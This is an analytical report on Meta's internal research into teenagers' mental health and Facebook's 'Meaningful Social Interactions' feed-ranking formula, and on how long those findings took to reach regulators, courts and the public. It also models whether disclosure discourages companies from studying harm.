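The experiments don't settle whether the apps harm teenagers. Both of Allcott's studies recruited only adults, and in both, people left the apps while most of their friends stayed. A teenager who quits alone may miss invitations and jokes, so she might gain more if her whole class quit. But any early gain could also fade as the novelty of the break wears off.

In a 2024 review, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments on social media and mental health and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, which he couldn't distinguish from zero. He concluded that the experiments didn't support claims of harm. In a 2025 review, Laura Lemahieu and colleagues combined ten studies of people who gave up social media and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction.

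Zach Rausch and Jonathan Haidt replied to Ferguson in a 2025 commentary listed in The Anxious Generation's *Tech and Society Lab at NYU*. They argued that his average combined very short breaks, when people may miss the apps, with breaks of several weeks, which tend to show more benefit. This criticism seems fair. But Ferguson's figure is almost the same as the 0.09 that Allcott and his colleagues found in 2018, so the two sides disagree more about how certain the average effect is and whether it matters than about its size.

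In a paper summarized in NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment*, Haidt and Rausch also distinguish whether ordinary use is safe for an adolescent from whether smartphones and social media caused the rise in mental illness that began in the early 2010s. People often treat these as one question in public debate. Haidt and Rausch conclude that social media is harming young people on a scale large enough to affect whole populations. Someone could accept that some girls are harmed and still doubt this larger claim, because a national trend may have many causes. Meta's experiments bear only on the question of safety.

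In a 2025 consensus statement, Valerio Capraro, Haidt and more than a hundred other researchers were more cautious. They described links between social media and problems such as body dissatisfaction among girls, but the statement's title refers only to "potential negative impacts", and most of the evidence they assessed was about associations. The experiments make it likely that leaving Facebook slightly improves the average adult's mood. They don't establish how much Instagram harms teenagers, and a weak average effect doesn't prove that it harms few of them.

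### What an overseer would have learned in 2020

An overseer who saw the Mercury slides in September 2020 would have learned little new about Facebook's effect on mood, because Allcott and his colleagues had published their result six months earlier, from a longer experiment with a known method. According to the plaintiffs' brief, a Facebook economist wrote internally in December 2020 that an experiment had found a one-month break improved well-being. The economist was probably citing the published study, since Mercury's pilot lasted a week, but the plaintiffs present the finding as part of Meta's internal research.

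The slides would have been more useful for checking what Facebook told Congress. That same month, senators asked the company whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls was correlated with more signs of depression or anxiety, and it answered "No." The pilot result concerned people who quit and wasn't specifically about girls, so it doesn't contradict this answer. The study's design is harder to reconcile with the answer, because Facebook had planned to match people's responses about well-being with records of how they used its apps. Instagram had already matched data this way in its spring survey of social comparison. Facebook could therefore have measured the correlation, even if it had not yet done so.

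An overseer would also have learned that Facebook had designed a month-long experiment covering Instagram and abandoned it after an unfavourable pilot, and that its head of global affairs doubted the explanation. That would have justified asking for the sample size, the full results and the reasons for stopping. The overseer could also have asked Facebook to fix the design and run the experiment with older teenagers, with their parents' consent. This would have been far more useful than the pilot, because nobody had run a large deactivation experiment on teenagers who used Instagram.

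## What Facebook's research on feed ranking found

Facebook could study its feed more directly than it could study teenagers' moods, because staff could change the ranking of posts for some users and count what those users saw and shared. The research is fairly good evidence of what the feed rewarded, but much weaker evidence of how it affected users' politics. Most of the research concerns the 2018 redesign around Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI).

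### How the formula worked

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less, and they kept posting less about their own lives. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported that staff never worked out why but feared that people might eventually leave. In public, the company talked about well-being. It promised in December 2017 to make its service "more about social interaction and less about spending time", and Zuckerberg said the next month that he expected people to spend less time there. Facebook was probably motivated both by concern for well-being and by fear of losing users. In an internal training video, an employee mentioned an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

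Facebook already took reactions, comments and shares into account when it ranked posts. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that it would now also predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends. In simplified form, the software did the following each time someone opened the feed:

1. It predicted how likely that person was to like, react to, comment on or reshare each available post.
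2. It multiplied each prediction by the points for that kind of interaction.
3. It reduced the result if the people interacting were not close.
4. It added everything up and put the posts with the highest scores near the top.

*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the full ranking system used more than 10,000 signals and also marked down posts that Facebook considered bad.

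Staff had little more than a month to choose the points. Metz reported in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that staff surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions felt meaningful. They also examined experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would post in response. The points therefore partly reflected what kept people posting. Many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared, but Facebook made a plain reshare worth five likes.

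| Interaction | Points at launch |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare, usually one with at least five different words | 30 |

Replies to event invitations also earned 15 points according to Metz, or up to 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz. Facebook halved the total for members of the same group and multiplied it by 0.3 for strangers.

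### A garden photo and a political insult

Suppose one of a user's two friends has posted a photo of her garden, and the other has posted an insult about a politician. The chances below are invented, and the calculation ignores the rest of the system.

| Predicted action | Points | Garden photo: chance | Garden photo: score | Insult: chance | Insult: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 4% | 0.04 |
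| Emoji reaction | 5 | 1% ("love") | 0.05 | 4% ("angry") | 0.20 |
| Plain reshare | 5 | 0% | 0 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.2% | 0.06 | 2% | 0.60 |
| Total | | | 0.31 | | 0.94 |

The user is much more likely to respond to the photo, but the insult scores three times as high. If the insult came from a stranger, its score would fall to 0.28, slightly below the photo's.

Facebook lowered emoji reactions to four points in 2018 and to 1.5 in 2020. In September 2020 it cut "angry" to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two. With those last values, the insult would still score 0.74 and the photo 0.28, because most of the insult's advantage comes from long comments rather than the anger points, which became the best-known part of the formula.

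Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that Merrill and Oremus made it sound as if Facebook singled out anger, when all five new emojis earned the same points. The Cato Institute added that people used "love" at least 25 times as often as "angry". An internal document from 2020 put weekly use at 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" ones. At the point values used at launch, "angry" would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three reactions. But the feed ranks posts against one another, so a reaction that is rare overall can still lift the posts that attract it.

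In 2017 Facebook told the news site Mashable that it weighted reactions just "a little more than likes", although it was counting each reaction as five likes.

### What staff found

In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One BuzzFeed post that did well on Facebook was a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race.

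Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's staff checked part of his complaint. A November 2018 memo reported that links with more negative comments got more clicks, both for BuzzFeed and for 13 other popular publishers and sites. This was a correlation, and provocative stories might attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking. The memo's author worried that publishers could see the pattern too and would tailor their stories to it.

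Political parties told Facebook they had already changed their posts to suit its new ranking. In an April 2019 report, two of its researchers described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that the ranking had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Politicians have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their own nastiness, but these parties were admitting to behaviour that did them no credit, and several in different countries gave the same explanation.

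Hagey and Horwitz also cite an outside firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% over 15 months. This is much weaker evidence, because the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, before Facebook changed the feed.

Facebook's staff could measure the spread of bad content better than its effect on politics. They found that misinformation, "toxicity" and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts. In 2019 they found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation. A data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. Facebook often demoted a bad post by halving its score. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion, and those could still reach the top of the feed with half their score.

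The redesign had benefits too. According to one memo, posts from close friends and relatives were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful.

### Which fixes Facebook adopted

| Proposal | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Show fewer "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original author | April 2019 | Facebook did this in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia |
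| Push down posts that drew disproportionate anger | April 2019 | Facebook adopted it, but its scope and effect are unclear |
| Give "angry" fewer points than other reactions | From July 2019 | Facebook refused in 2019 and agreed in September 2020 |
| Stop favouring posts likely to draw shares and comments further down a chain of reshares ("downstream MSI") | By spring 2020 | Facebook did this for political and health posts, but Zuckerberg resisted going further |
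| Reduce the reach of pages that relied on "manufactured virality" | April 2020 | Staff set it aside after Zuckerberg's feedback |

The decision on downstream MSI is the clearest evidence of a commercial trade-off. Early tests had shown that the change reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, wrote after briefing Zuckerberg in April 2020 that he was open to testing it more widely, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook was therefore judging the change partly by its effect on MSI, the metric the formula was designed to increase.

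The plan for pages was well targeted. TIME reported that the pages it covered accounted for 64% of views of misinformation from pages but only 19% of all page views.

Some of the measures staff favoured didn't require Facebook to judge content. In *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note, a Facebook team proposed a month-long test in countries at risk of violence, excluding the United States. The test would compare slowing fast-moving reshares, demoting deep reshares and removing downstream MSI from all posts. The team liked these changes because they also worked where Facebook had few fact-checkers and its software often failed to recognize political posts. It wrote that all three had "proven effects" on misinformation, but a colleague pointed out that one of the linked analyses used only American data.

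Facebook had more respectable reasons for its delay in changing the weight of anger reactions. Some employees argued that anger was a "core human emotion" and that protest movements against corrupt governments might need it. After Facebook rejected the 2019 proposal at the last minute, a staff member wrote that "the voice of caution won out". By July 2020 staff were choosing between zero and half a point for anger, and they asked the communications department which was "more externally defendable".

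After Facebook cut the value to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook was unaffected. Merrill and Oremus concluded that there had been no trade-off after all. This is good evidence that Facebook could have acted sooner with little effect on user activity. However, it changed several other values at about the same time, including those for very short comments, and some of the improvement may have come from those changes.

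### Facebook's reply

Andy Stone, the company's spokesman, told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and pointed out that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people would find ways to exploit any such formula and that the integrity team was there to limit the damage. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", since Facebook had long used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested several versions before launch.

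The evidence only partly supports Facebook's claim that it gave up some of users' time on the platform for their well-being. Hagey and Horwitz reported that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But according to a November 2019 research note quoted by Metz, MSI increased daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds. Both accounts could be right if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook and scrolled more. In that case, the company gave up less than Zuckerberg's announcement implied.

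Nick Clegg and Mosseri also warned against removing ranking altogether. Media Matters quotes the argument that users would then see more hate speech and misinformation, because the ranking software works like a "giant spam filter".

### The 2020 election experiments

Outside academics tested some of these claims with Meta during the 2020 election, in the project that also produced the large deactivation study. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed, newest posts first, for three months. A second experiment removed reshared posts, and a third reduced posts from politically like-minded sources. Tech Policy Press summarizes all three.

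| Change to the Facebook feed | Effect on what people saw | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Over two-thirds more from untrustworthy sources, but almost half as much uncivil content | None detected |
| No reshared posts | Untrustworthy news sources fell from 6.2% to 2.5% | None detected |
| About a third less from like-minded sources | Less uncivil content and misinformation | None detected |

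Clegg and Mosseri were right about misinformation, but people with the chronological feed saw fewer insults and slurs. The second experiment supports the staff's view of reshares, since removing them more than halved the share of untrustworthy news. All three experiments support Stone on polarization, at least over three months among American adults.

But by the time the experiments began on 24 September 2020, Facebook had removed downstream MSI from political posts and was cutting the points for anger reactions to zero. The experiments therefore did not test the 2018 formula, and the comparison group had a milder feed than the one staff had complained about.

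The experiments also couldn't test what the Polish and Spanish parties had described. If a party writes nastier posts because most voters have a ranked feed, a volunteer with a chronological feed sees them too. To measure that effect, researchers would have to change the feed for a whole country and watch how its politicians responded. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomized trials rest on assumptions that social media can easily violate, especially for questions about society as a whole.

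A year after the results appeared, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election, many of them while the chronological experiment was running. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a different set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period.

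The correction could be large. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological level is 100, the ranked feed was at 59. Undoing a 24% cut raises that to about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), so the ordinary ranked feed would have had only 22% less. This assumes that the emergency changes applied throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. But the drop began on 3 November and overlapped with little more than half of the experiment, so the true correction is probably smaller. Clegg's point about misinformation still holds, but in a weaker form.

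The finding on polarization is harder to correct. If the emergency changes made the ranked feed less polarizing, they may have hidden a difference that would exist in normal times, but nobody can calculate how large it would be. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that *Science*, which had published the experiment, printed an editorial alongside the criticism because its editors wanted a more prominent caveat. The emergency changes are also evidence that Facebook could reduce misinformation quickly when it chose to.

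In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) later tested feed ranking without relying on a platform's cooperation. They reordered the feeds of 1,256 people on X for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, using a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Changing the position of those posts altered affective polarization, meaning how people feel about the other party's supporters. Although the study tested X in 2024 rather than Facebook in 2018, its result makes it harder to argue that ranking has no effect on those feelings.

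Stone was probably right that MSI did not cause the world's divisions. Most of Facebook's researchers had made the narrower claim that the formula rewarded hostile and false posts and that publishers and political parties adapted to it. The experiments do little to weaken that claim, and the one on reshares strengthens it.

### Why the youth lawsuits mostly left ranking out

Outsiders had noticed some of these effects before the leak. Nieman Lab (2021) recalled a 2019 report that the redesign had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that "angry" was the dominant reaction on many pages. But they couldn't see the points or the rejected fixes. Facebook keeps the point values secret, often saying that it doesn't want to show people with bad intentions how to exploit them.

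In June 2018 Republican leaders, including Kevin McCarthy, then the House majority leader, complained to Facebook executives about its feed redesign. According to Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign, the executives said the aim was to counter misinformation. If he is right, McCarthy heard that explanation months before Facebook's own staff reported that the redesign was rewarding sensational posts. Congress learned of the staff's warnings from Haugen, and a consortium of 17 news organizations obtained redacted copies of the documents. The public could read many of the ranking documents only after Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published 37 files in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

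The lawsuits revealed much less about ranking than about teenagers, partly because Section 230 bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts, and choosing and ordering posts is much of what a publisher does. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that the protection covers algorithms that recommend users' posts. The Supreme Court did not decide the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed with the New York court and treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech.

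In November 2023, Judge Gonzalez Rogers considered each alleged design defect in the federal youth litigation separately. She held that Section 230 barred product defect claims over the use of algorithms to promote addictive engagement. She allowed claims over defects such as weak parental controls and age checks, because a company could fix these without changing which posts it published. She also let plaintiffs argue that the companies had failed to warn users of risks they knew about. Lawyers therefore had good reason to concentrate on features other than the algorithms and on what executives knew about compulsive use.

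Section 230 is less of an obstacle to a deception claim because such a claim concerns the company's own words. A state could have compared the company's phrase "a little more than likes" with the five points. But the ranking studies were mostly about adults and politics, while the youth plaintiffs had to prove harm to children. Nobody has an obvious legal claim over a more hostile election campaign, whereas a family can sue over a daughter's eating disorder and a school district can sue over the cost of counsellors.

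This affected what the public could learn later, because discovery covers the claims that survive dismissal. The court record on teenagers includes internal research from as late as 2023, but most of the public record on feed ranking still consists of documents Haugen copied before she left in May 2021.

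## How long each finding took to reach an overseer

Congress received Facebook's research on feed ranking in one batch in 2021, but some of Meta's research on teenagers came out only in court, in 2025 and 2026. The table below dates eight findings. The last column counts the disclosure delay in whole months:

delay in months = 12 × (difference in years) + (difference in months)

For the 2019 slide on body image, the delay from November 2019 to September 2021 is 22 months. When a date is given as "by" some month, that month is the latest that fits the evidence. The overseer may have had the finding earlier, which would make the delay shorter.

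| Finding | Company had it | Senior executives had it | Overseer had it | Public had it | Route | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under MSI, links with more negative comments got more clicks | Nov 2018 | Unknown | By Sept 2021 | Sept 2021 | Leak | 36 − 2 = 34 |
| Facebook's average effect on well-being was "slightly negative" | By April 2019 | April 2019 | By Oct 2023 | Nov 2023 | State investigation | 48 + 6 = 54 |
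| "One in three teen girls" | Nov 2019 | 2020? | By Sept 2021 | Sept 2021 | Leak | 24 − 2 = 22 |
| Project Mercury's pilot | Sept 2020 | Unknown | By Nov 2025 | Nov 2025 | Discovery | 60 + 2 = 62 |
| Social comparison survey of 100,000 people | Jan 2021 | Unknown | By Nov 2021 | By Nov 2021 | Leak | 10 |
| BEEF | July 2021 | Oct 2021 | By Nov 2023 | Nov 2023 | Whistleblower | 24 + 4 = 28 |
| Survey on uncontrolled use in 12 countries | 2023 | Unknown | By Nov 2025 | Nov 2025 | Discovery | 23 to 34 |
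| Teenagers saw more harmful content than adults | By July 2023 | Disputed | By Aug 2026 | Aug 2026 | Trial | 36 + 1 = 37 |

Some starting dates depend on what counts as having a finding. *Complaint for Personal Injuries* (2022), filed against Meta in federal court, lists the social comparison survey as a January 2021 document that *The Wall Street Journal* published that November. But the researchers finished questioning people in April 2020, and the delay is 19 months if counted from then. The "slightly negative" entry is a vice president's summary of scientific evidence rather than the result of one study. *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* gives only the year 2023 for the 12-country survey of 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers.

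The states' complaint of October 2023 included a count of reports to Meta about Instagram users under 13, going back to early 2019. When the states sued, the oldest reports were more than four years old and the newest only a few months old, so no single delay applies to all of them.

The dates for senior executives are the least certain. The last finding in the table comes from slides that Instagram's well-being team was preparing for Mosseri in July 2023. According to MLex (2026), teenagers were seeing content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and eating-disorder content at 2.5 times. In an internal chat on 7 July, staff complained that company lawyers were taking such figures out. Mosseri told the Oakland jury, "This is all news to me." But Francesco Fogu, a director of product design, testified that whatever the lawyers removed from the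 beginning of the slides, his team put back later on. If he is right, Mosseri may have seen the figures that summer.

Computer records could settle some of these questions. Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits* reported that a magistrate judge had ordered Meta to hand over data on who had worked on and viewed dozens of trial exhibits. The states had little time to use the data in court. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026) reports that the court approved the settlement on 26 August, one day after jurors saw the chat.

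### What overseers knew before the public did

A finding's publication date is only the latest date by which an overseer could have learned of it. Overseers learned of the leaked findings close to the date of publication. *Spence Complaint* (2022), a family's suit over their daughter's use of Instagram, says that Haugen gave her documents to the SEC and Congress in "late 2021", but Blumenthal had the two main slide decks before the hearing of 30 September.

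The gap is wider for documents that the states obtained through their own investigation. That investigation began in 2021, according to The Spokesman-Review's *41 states sue Meta, claiming Instagram, Facebook are addictive, harm kids*, and the states sued in October 2023. Their public complaint left out what Meta had marked confidential. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General announced that Meta had later agreed to unseal it, and in November 2023 the public could read about the "slightly negative" email. The states must have had the email before they quoted it. If Meta handed it over as soon as the states announced their investigation, in November 2021, the delay was 31 months instead of 54.

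The same reasoning applies with more force to Project Mercury. The public learned of the pilot from the brief of 21 November 2025, but the brief doesn't show when regulators learned of it. Insurance Journal reported that the school districts' lawyers had obtained the documents through discovery, without saying when. The states were suing Meta in the same federal litigation and could well have had the documents too. The delay was 14 months if an attorney general got the slides at the very start of the 2021 investigation, and 62 months if the attorney general first read about them in the brief. The evidence allows anything in between, so 62 months is only the upper limit.

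The exposure figures are an exception, because the states received the full chat on the same day as the jury. A magistrate judge had earlier accepted Meta's claim that attorney-client privilege covered parts of it. Judge Gonzalez Rogers overruled him that day, ruling that the lawyers had been giving business advice. MLex reported that the figures had not been public before, though the states may have had them earlier in another document.

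This case is more troubling than one in which no overseer thought to ask for the finding. The states were already investigating Meta when its employees wrote the messages. Although the states were using their legal power to demand documents, they got the full text only after almost three years of litigation. A company can have good reasons to consult lawyers about a presentation, but a dispute over whether the lawyers' comments are privileged can take years to resolve.

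### Why the average is misleading

If the delay for the 12-country survey is counted as 34 months, the average delay in the table is 35 months and the median is 34. Neither figure is a good estimate of how long Meta's findings usually stay private.

The most serious problem is that the table can include only findings that came out. Suppose a company produces ten findings in January 2020. Overseers learn of six of them after an average of 30 months and still don't know about the other four in January 2026, 72 months later. Someone who averages the six known delays gets 30 months. Counting the other four at their present age gives:

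(6 × 30 + 4 × 72) ÷ 10 = 46.8 months

The true average is higher than that, because those four delays haven't ended. Nobody outside Meta knows how many other findings have yet to reach an overseer. Documents are still coming out. *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* (Atkins, 2026) described filings that became public unredacted in October 2026, two months after the settlement with the states.

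This problem also makes the delays in recent years look shorter than they were. A finding from 2025 can appear in a table drawn up in late 2026 only if it came out in less than two years. The table leaves out any finding that Meta will keep private for five years, so a fall in the known delays would not prove that the company had become more open.

Findings appear to reach overseers faster through leaks than through lawsuits. The three leaked findings took between 10 and 34 months, while Mercury and the exposure figures may have taken 62 and 37. But Haugen disclosed everything at about the same time, so the differences among her documents mostly reflect when Facebook's staff wrote them. The MSI research has a longer delay than the social comparison survey because it was older when she copied it, not because Facebook guarded it more closely. She left Facebook in May 2021, so she could not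 have leaked anything produced later.

Haugen and the plaintiffs' lawyers also didn't choose the findings at random. Insurance Journal quotes Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, complaining of "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". He was criticizing the allegations, but selection also affects the delays, and it isn't clear whether it makes them look longer or shorter. A company may guard its most damaging findings longest, but employees are also most likely to leak those findings, while a dull result may never be disclosed because nobody cares enough to do so.

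The table also omits research that Meta published itself, such as its 2019 paper on problematic use. Including it would lower the average, although publication isn't always quick. The academics who worked with Meta on the 2020 election finished their three-month feed experiments in December 2020 and published the first results in 2023, about two and a half years later. That is close to the delay for some of the leaked findings, even though nobody was hiding the results. Further analysis and peer review slow scientific publication, but an overseer doesn't have to wait for either. The person who wrote the BEEF deck planned to start briefing colleagues within three months of the survey, and could have briefed a regulator on the same schedule.

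### How delay misleads an overseer

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, offers a way to understand why these delays matter. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, such as a thermostat, a pilot, a company's management or a government agency, needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the process it is trying to control, and feedback to keep that model up to date. Many accidents happen when the model no longer matches the process. The controller may then do something that makes sense according to the model but is dangerous in reality.

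Late feedback is one cause of a mismatch. Imagine driving a car by watching a screen that shows the road two seconds late. At 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres an hour, the car is 50 metres further on than the picture suggests. The error depends on both the delay and the speed:

error = speed × delay

Social media companies change their products constantly, so a three-year-old finding may no longer apply when a regulator sees it. It can still be useful if the product has barely changed.

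Some findings were out of date by the time overseers saw them. When Congress learned in September 2021 that Facebook had counted an angry reaction as five likes, Facebook had been counting it as zero for about a year. A law against giving angry reactions extra points would have banned something the company no longer did. The figures jurors saw on teenagers' exposure to harmful content described Instagram in 2023, before Meta introduced Teen Accounts in 2024. Teenagers may now see much less harmful content or about the same amount, and the 2023 figures aren't enough to tell which.

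Executives are also controllers in this sense. After a lawyer edited the 2023 slides, Fogu wrote that the changes "could change the outcome of the discussions". He later testified that the meeting with Mosseri led to Teen Accounts, so Mosseri evidently learned enough to act. But if lawyers keep bad numbers from an executive to protect him in court, he may misunderstand his own product.

### What the Senate did with Facebook's answer

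In December 2020, Facebook told the Senate Judiciary Committee "No" when asked whether it could link teenage girls' heavier use to depression or anxiety. In Leveson's terms, this answer was feedback. A senator who believed it would have concluded that Facebook lacked the means to study the problem and that demanding its research had little point.

When Facebook replied to the senators, its survey of teenagers' mental health was 14 months old and the "one in three" slide was 13 months old. The answers to Instagram's social comparison survey were eight months old, and the Mercury slides were three months old. None of this research established the correlation the senators had asked about, but all of it was evidence that Facebook could study the subject.

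The committee is not known to have followed up with a subpoena for the research. If it had better understood what research Facebook had, it could have asked for particular studies by name, or asked Facebook to calculate the correlation. Senators acted quickly once they had the documents. The subcommittee on consumer protection questioned Davis 16 days after the *Journal*'s article on teenage girls appeared. Senators could have held a similar hearing up to nine months earlier if Facebook had described its research in December 2020.

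It might not have, though. Control of the Senate changed hands in January 2021, and committees have many other things to do. The senators may also have doubted the answer and chosen not to press. Leveson's account explains how missing information can lead a reasonable overseer to do nothing, but it can't establish that this was the committee's reason.

It is even harder to say whether earlier disclosure would have prevented any harm. A rough estimate would multiply four things:

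harm avoided = teenagers affected × harm per teenager per month × months gained × share of the harm that the overseer's action removes

Facebook's documents show roughly how many teenagers used Instagram, and a better answer in December 2020 might have gained nine months. But no experiment has measured Instagram's average effect on teenagers well enough to estimate the harm per month, and nobody knows what the committee would have made Facebook change.

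Overseers were also slow to secure changes after they knew. The settlement came in August 2026, 59 months after Haugen's leak in September 2021. That is more than twice the 22 months that the "one in three" slide took to reach Congress. If overseers had been warned nine months earlier, the settlement might have come nine months earlier, or it might have come no sooner.

Even a change that Meta had already tested doesn't yield an estimate. Instagram had the results of Project Daisy, its test of hiding like counts, in January 2020, 79 months before the settlement made hidden like counts the default for teenagers. But the experiment had detected no improvement in how young people felt.

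## Whether disclosure makes companies stop studying harm

A company that expects a jury to see its research has a reason to do less of it or to write less of it down. If companies react that way, overseers who force earlier disclosure will get findings sooner but get fewer of them. Disclosure delay would shrink, but detection delay would grow because the company itself would learn of harm later or not at all.

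Meta's court losses in Santa Fe and Los Angeles in March 2026 revived this worry because lawyers in both trials relied on internal research. In *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, Eberly summarizes a CNBC article of 29 March on the two verdicts. He writes that since Haugen's leak, concern has grown that companies will cut back sensitive research or restrict access to their data. The outside researchers in CNBC's article feared that AI companies in particular would neglect their products' effects on people.

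It is hard to test whether disclosure makes companies stop studying harm, because outsiders can see little evidence of studies that a company decides not to run. Brian Boland, a former Meta executive, told the Los Angeles jury in February that the company was a "black box" and explained, "You don't know what's happening inside of it" (Dinzeo, 2026, *In US social media trial, Meta's internal records complicate its youth narrative*).

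### When a study is worth the risk

Suppose a company is deciding whether to study a feature that may harm teenagers. Four quantities matter:

- *V* is what the study is worth to the product, after subtracting its cost.
- *p* is the chance that the study finds harm.
- *q* is the chance that an overseer or a plaintiff then obtains the finding.
- *L* is the added liability, meaning what the company would pay because it had the finding, on top of anything it would have paid anyway.

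A company that cares only about money runs the study if

V > p × q × L

Suppose, hypothetically, that a study of a feature is worth $2 million to a company, has a 50% chance of finding harm, and would add $100 million in liability if it found harm and the finding were exposed. If the chance of exposure is 1%, the expected liability is 0.5 × 0.01 × $100 million, or $0.5 million, so the company runs the study. Then an employee at another company leaks documents, lawsuits follow, and the chance of exposure rises to 10%. The expected liability is now $5 million, so the company drops the study, although the feature is just as likely to be harmful as before.

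Internal research adds much less liability than the sums in the headlines. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, counts $42 billion in recent penalties against Meta. But $25 billion of that appears to be New Mexico's award over Cambridge Analytica and Facebook's public statements, an award that had little to do with research on teenagers. Most of the rest is the states' settlement, which also covered claims about children's data. Plaintiffs could have pursued some of these claims without an internal study, using outside experts or, as New Mexico did, investigators posing as children. A study can also reduce what a company owes if it leads the company to fix a harmful feature in time.

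A company's incentive to study harm also depends on the legal rule. For a service aimed at the general public, the children's privacy law COPPA applies only if the company has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting data from a child under 13. A company that counts its under-age users therefore creates the knowledge that triggers the law. Ignorance is a weaker defense against a negligence claim, because the court considers what a careful company would have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that manufacturers must keep up with the science and test their own products.

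Negligence law therefore already includes a kind of penalty for not looking. To add one to the example, let *N* be the penalty and *s* the chance of having to pay it. The company now runs the study if

V + s × N > p × q × L

With a penalty of $80 million and a 5% chance of paying it, the left side is $2 million + $4 million = $6 million. That exceeds $5 million, so the study goes ahead after all.

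But the company can also do the study and write down very little. Suppose an oral briefing is worth only $1.2 million, because colleagues can't check it or come back to it later, but it cuts the chance of exposure to 1%.

| Choice | Value to the product | Expected liability or penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study with a full written report | $2 million | $5 million | −$3 million |
| Study with an oral briefing | $1.2 million | $0.5 million | +$0.7 million |
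| No study | 0 | $4 million | −$4 million |

The oral briefing is the company's best option with or without the penalty. So a penalty for not studying harm can lead a company to study it without producing anything an overseer could read. On these numbers, exposure would probably reduce what companies write down more than what they find out.

### What two researchers said about virtual reality

The most detailed allegations that Meta restricted research after Haugen's leak concern virtual reality (VR), in which people wear headsets and meet as animated figures. Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta for six years until 2024, and Cayce Savage, a researcher there from 2019 to 2023, testified about VR to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Meta 'Consistently' Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025). They were two of six whistleblowers who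 accused Meta that month of suppressing safety research. Both later answered senators' questions in writing.

In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) wrote that after the leak, Meta's lawyers reviewed and edited the results in nearly every report he published. They told him that some studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. After one of his studies found that VR caused emotional and psychological harm, particularly to women, a lawyer told him to remove every question about emotion or psychological well-being from his surveys. When he objected, she replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

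Savage was the only researcher on her team who specialized in young people. In 2022 Meta was preparing to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, and she wanted to interview children of that age. According to Savage (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, Meta's lawyers never let her. She also could not study how many under-age children were using VR or what was happening to them there, so she read public app reviews instead.

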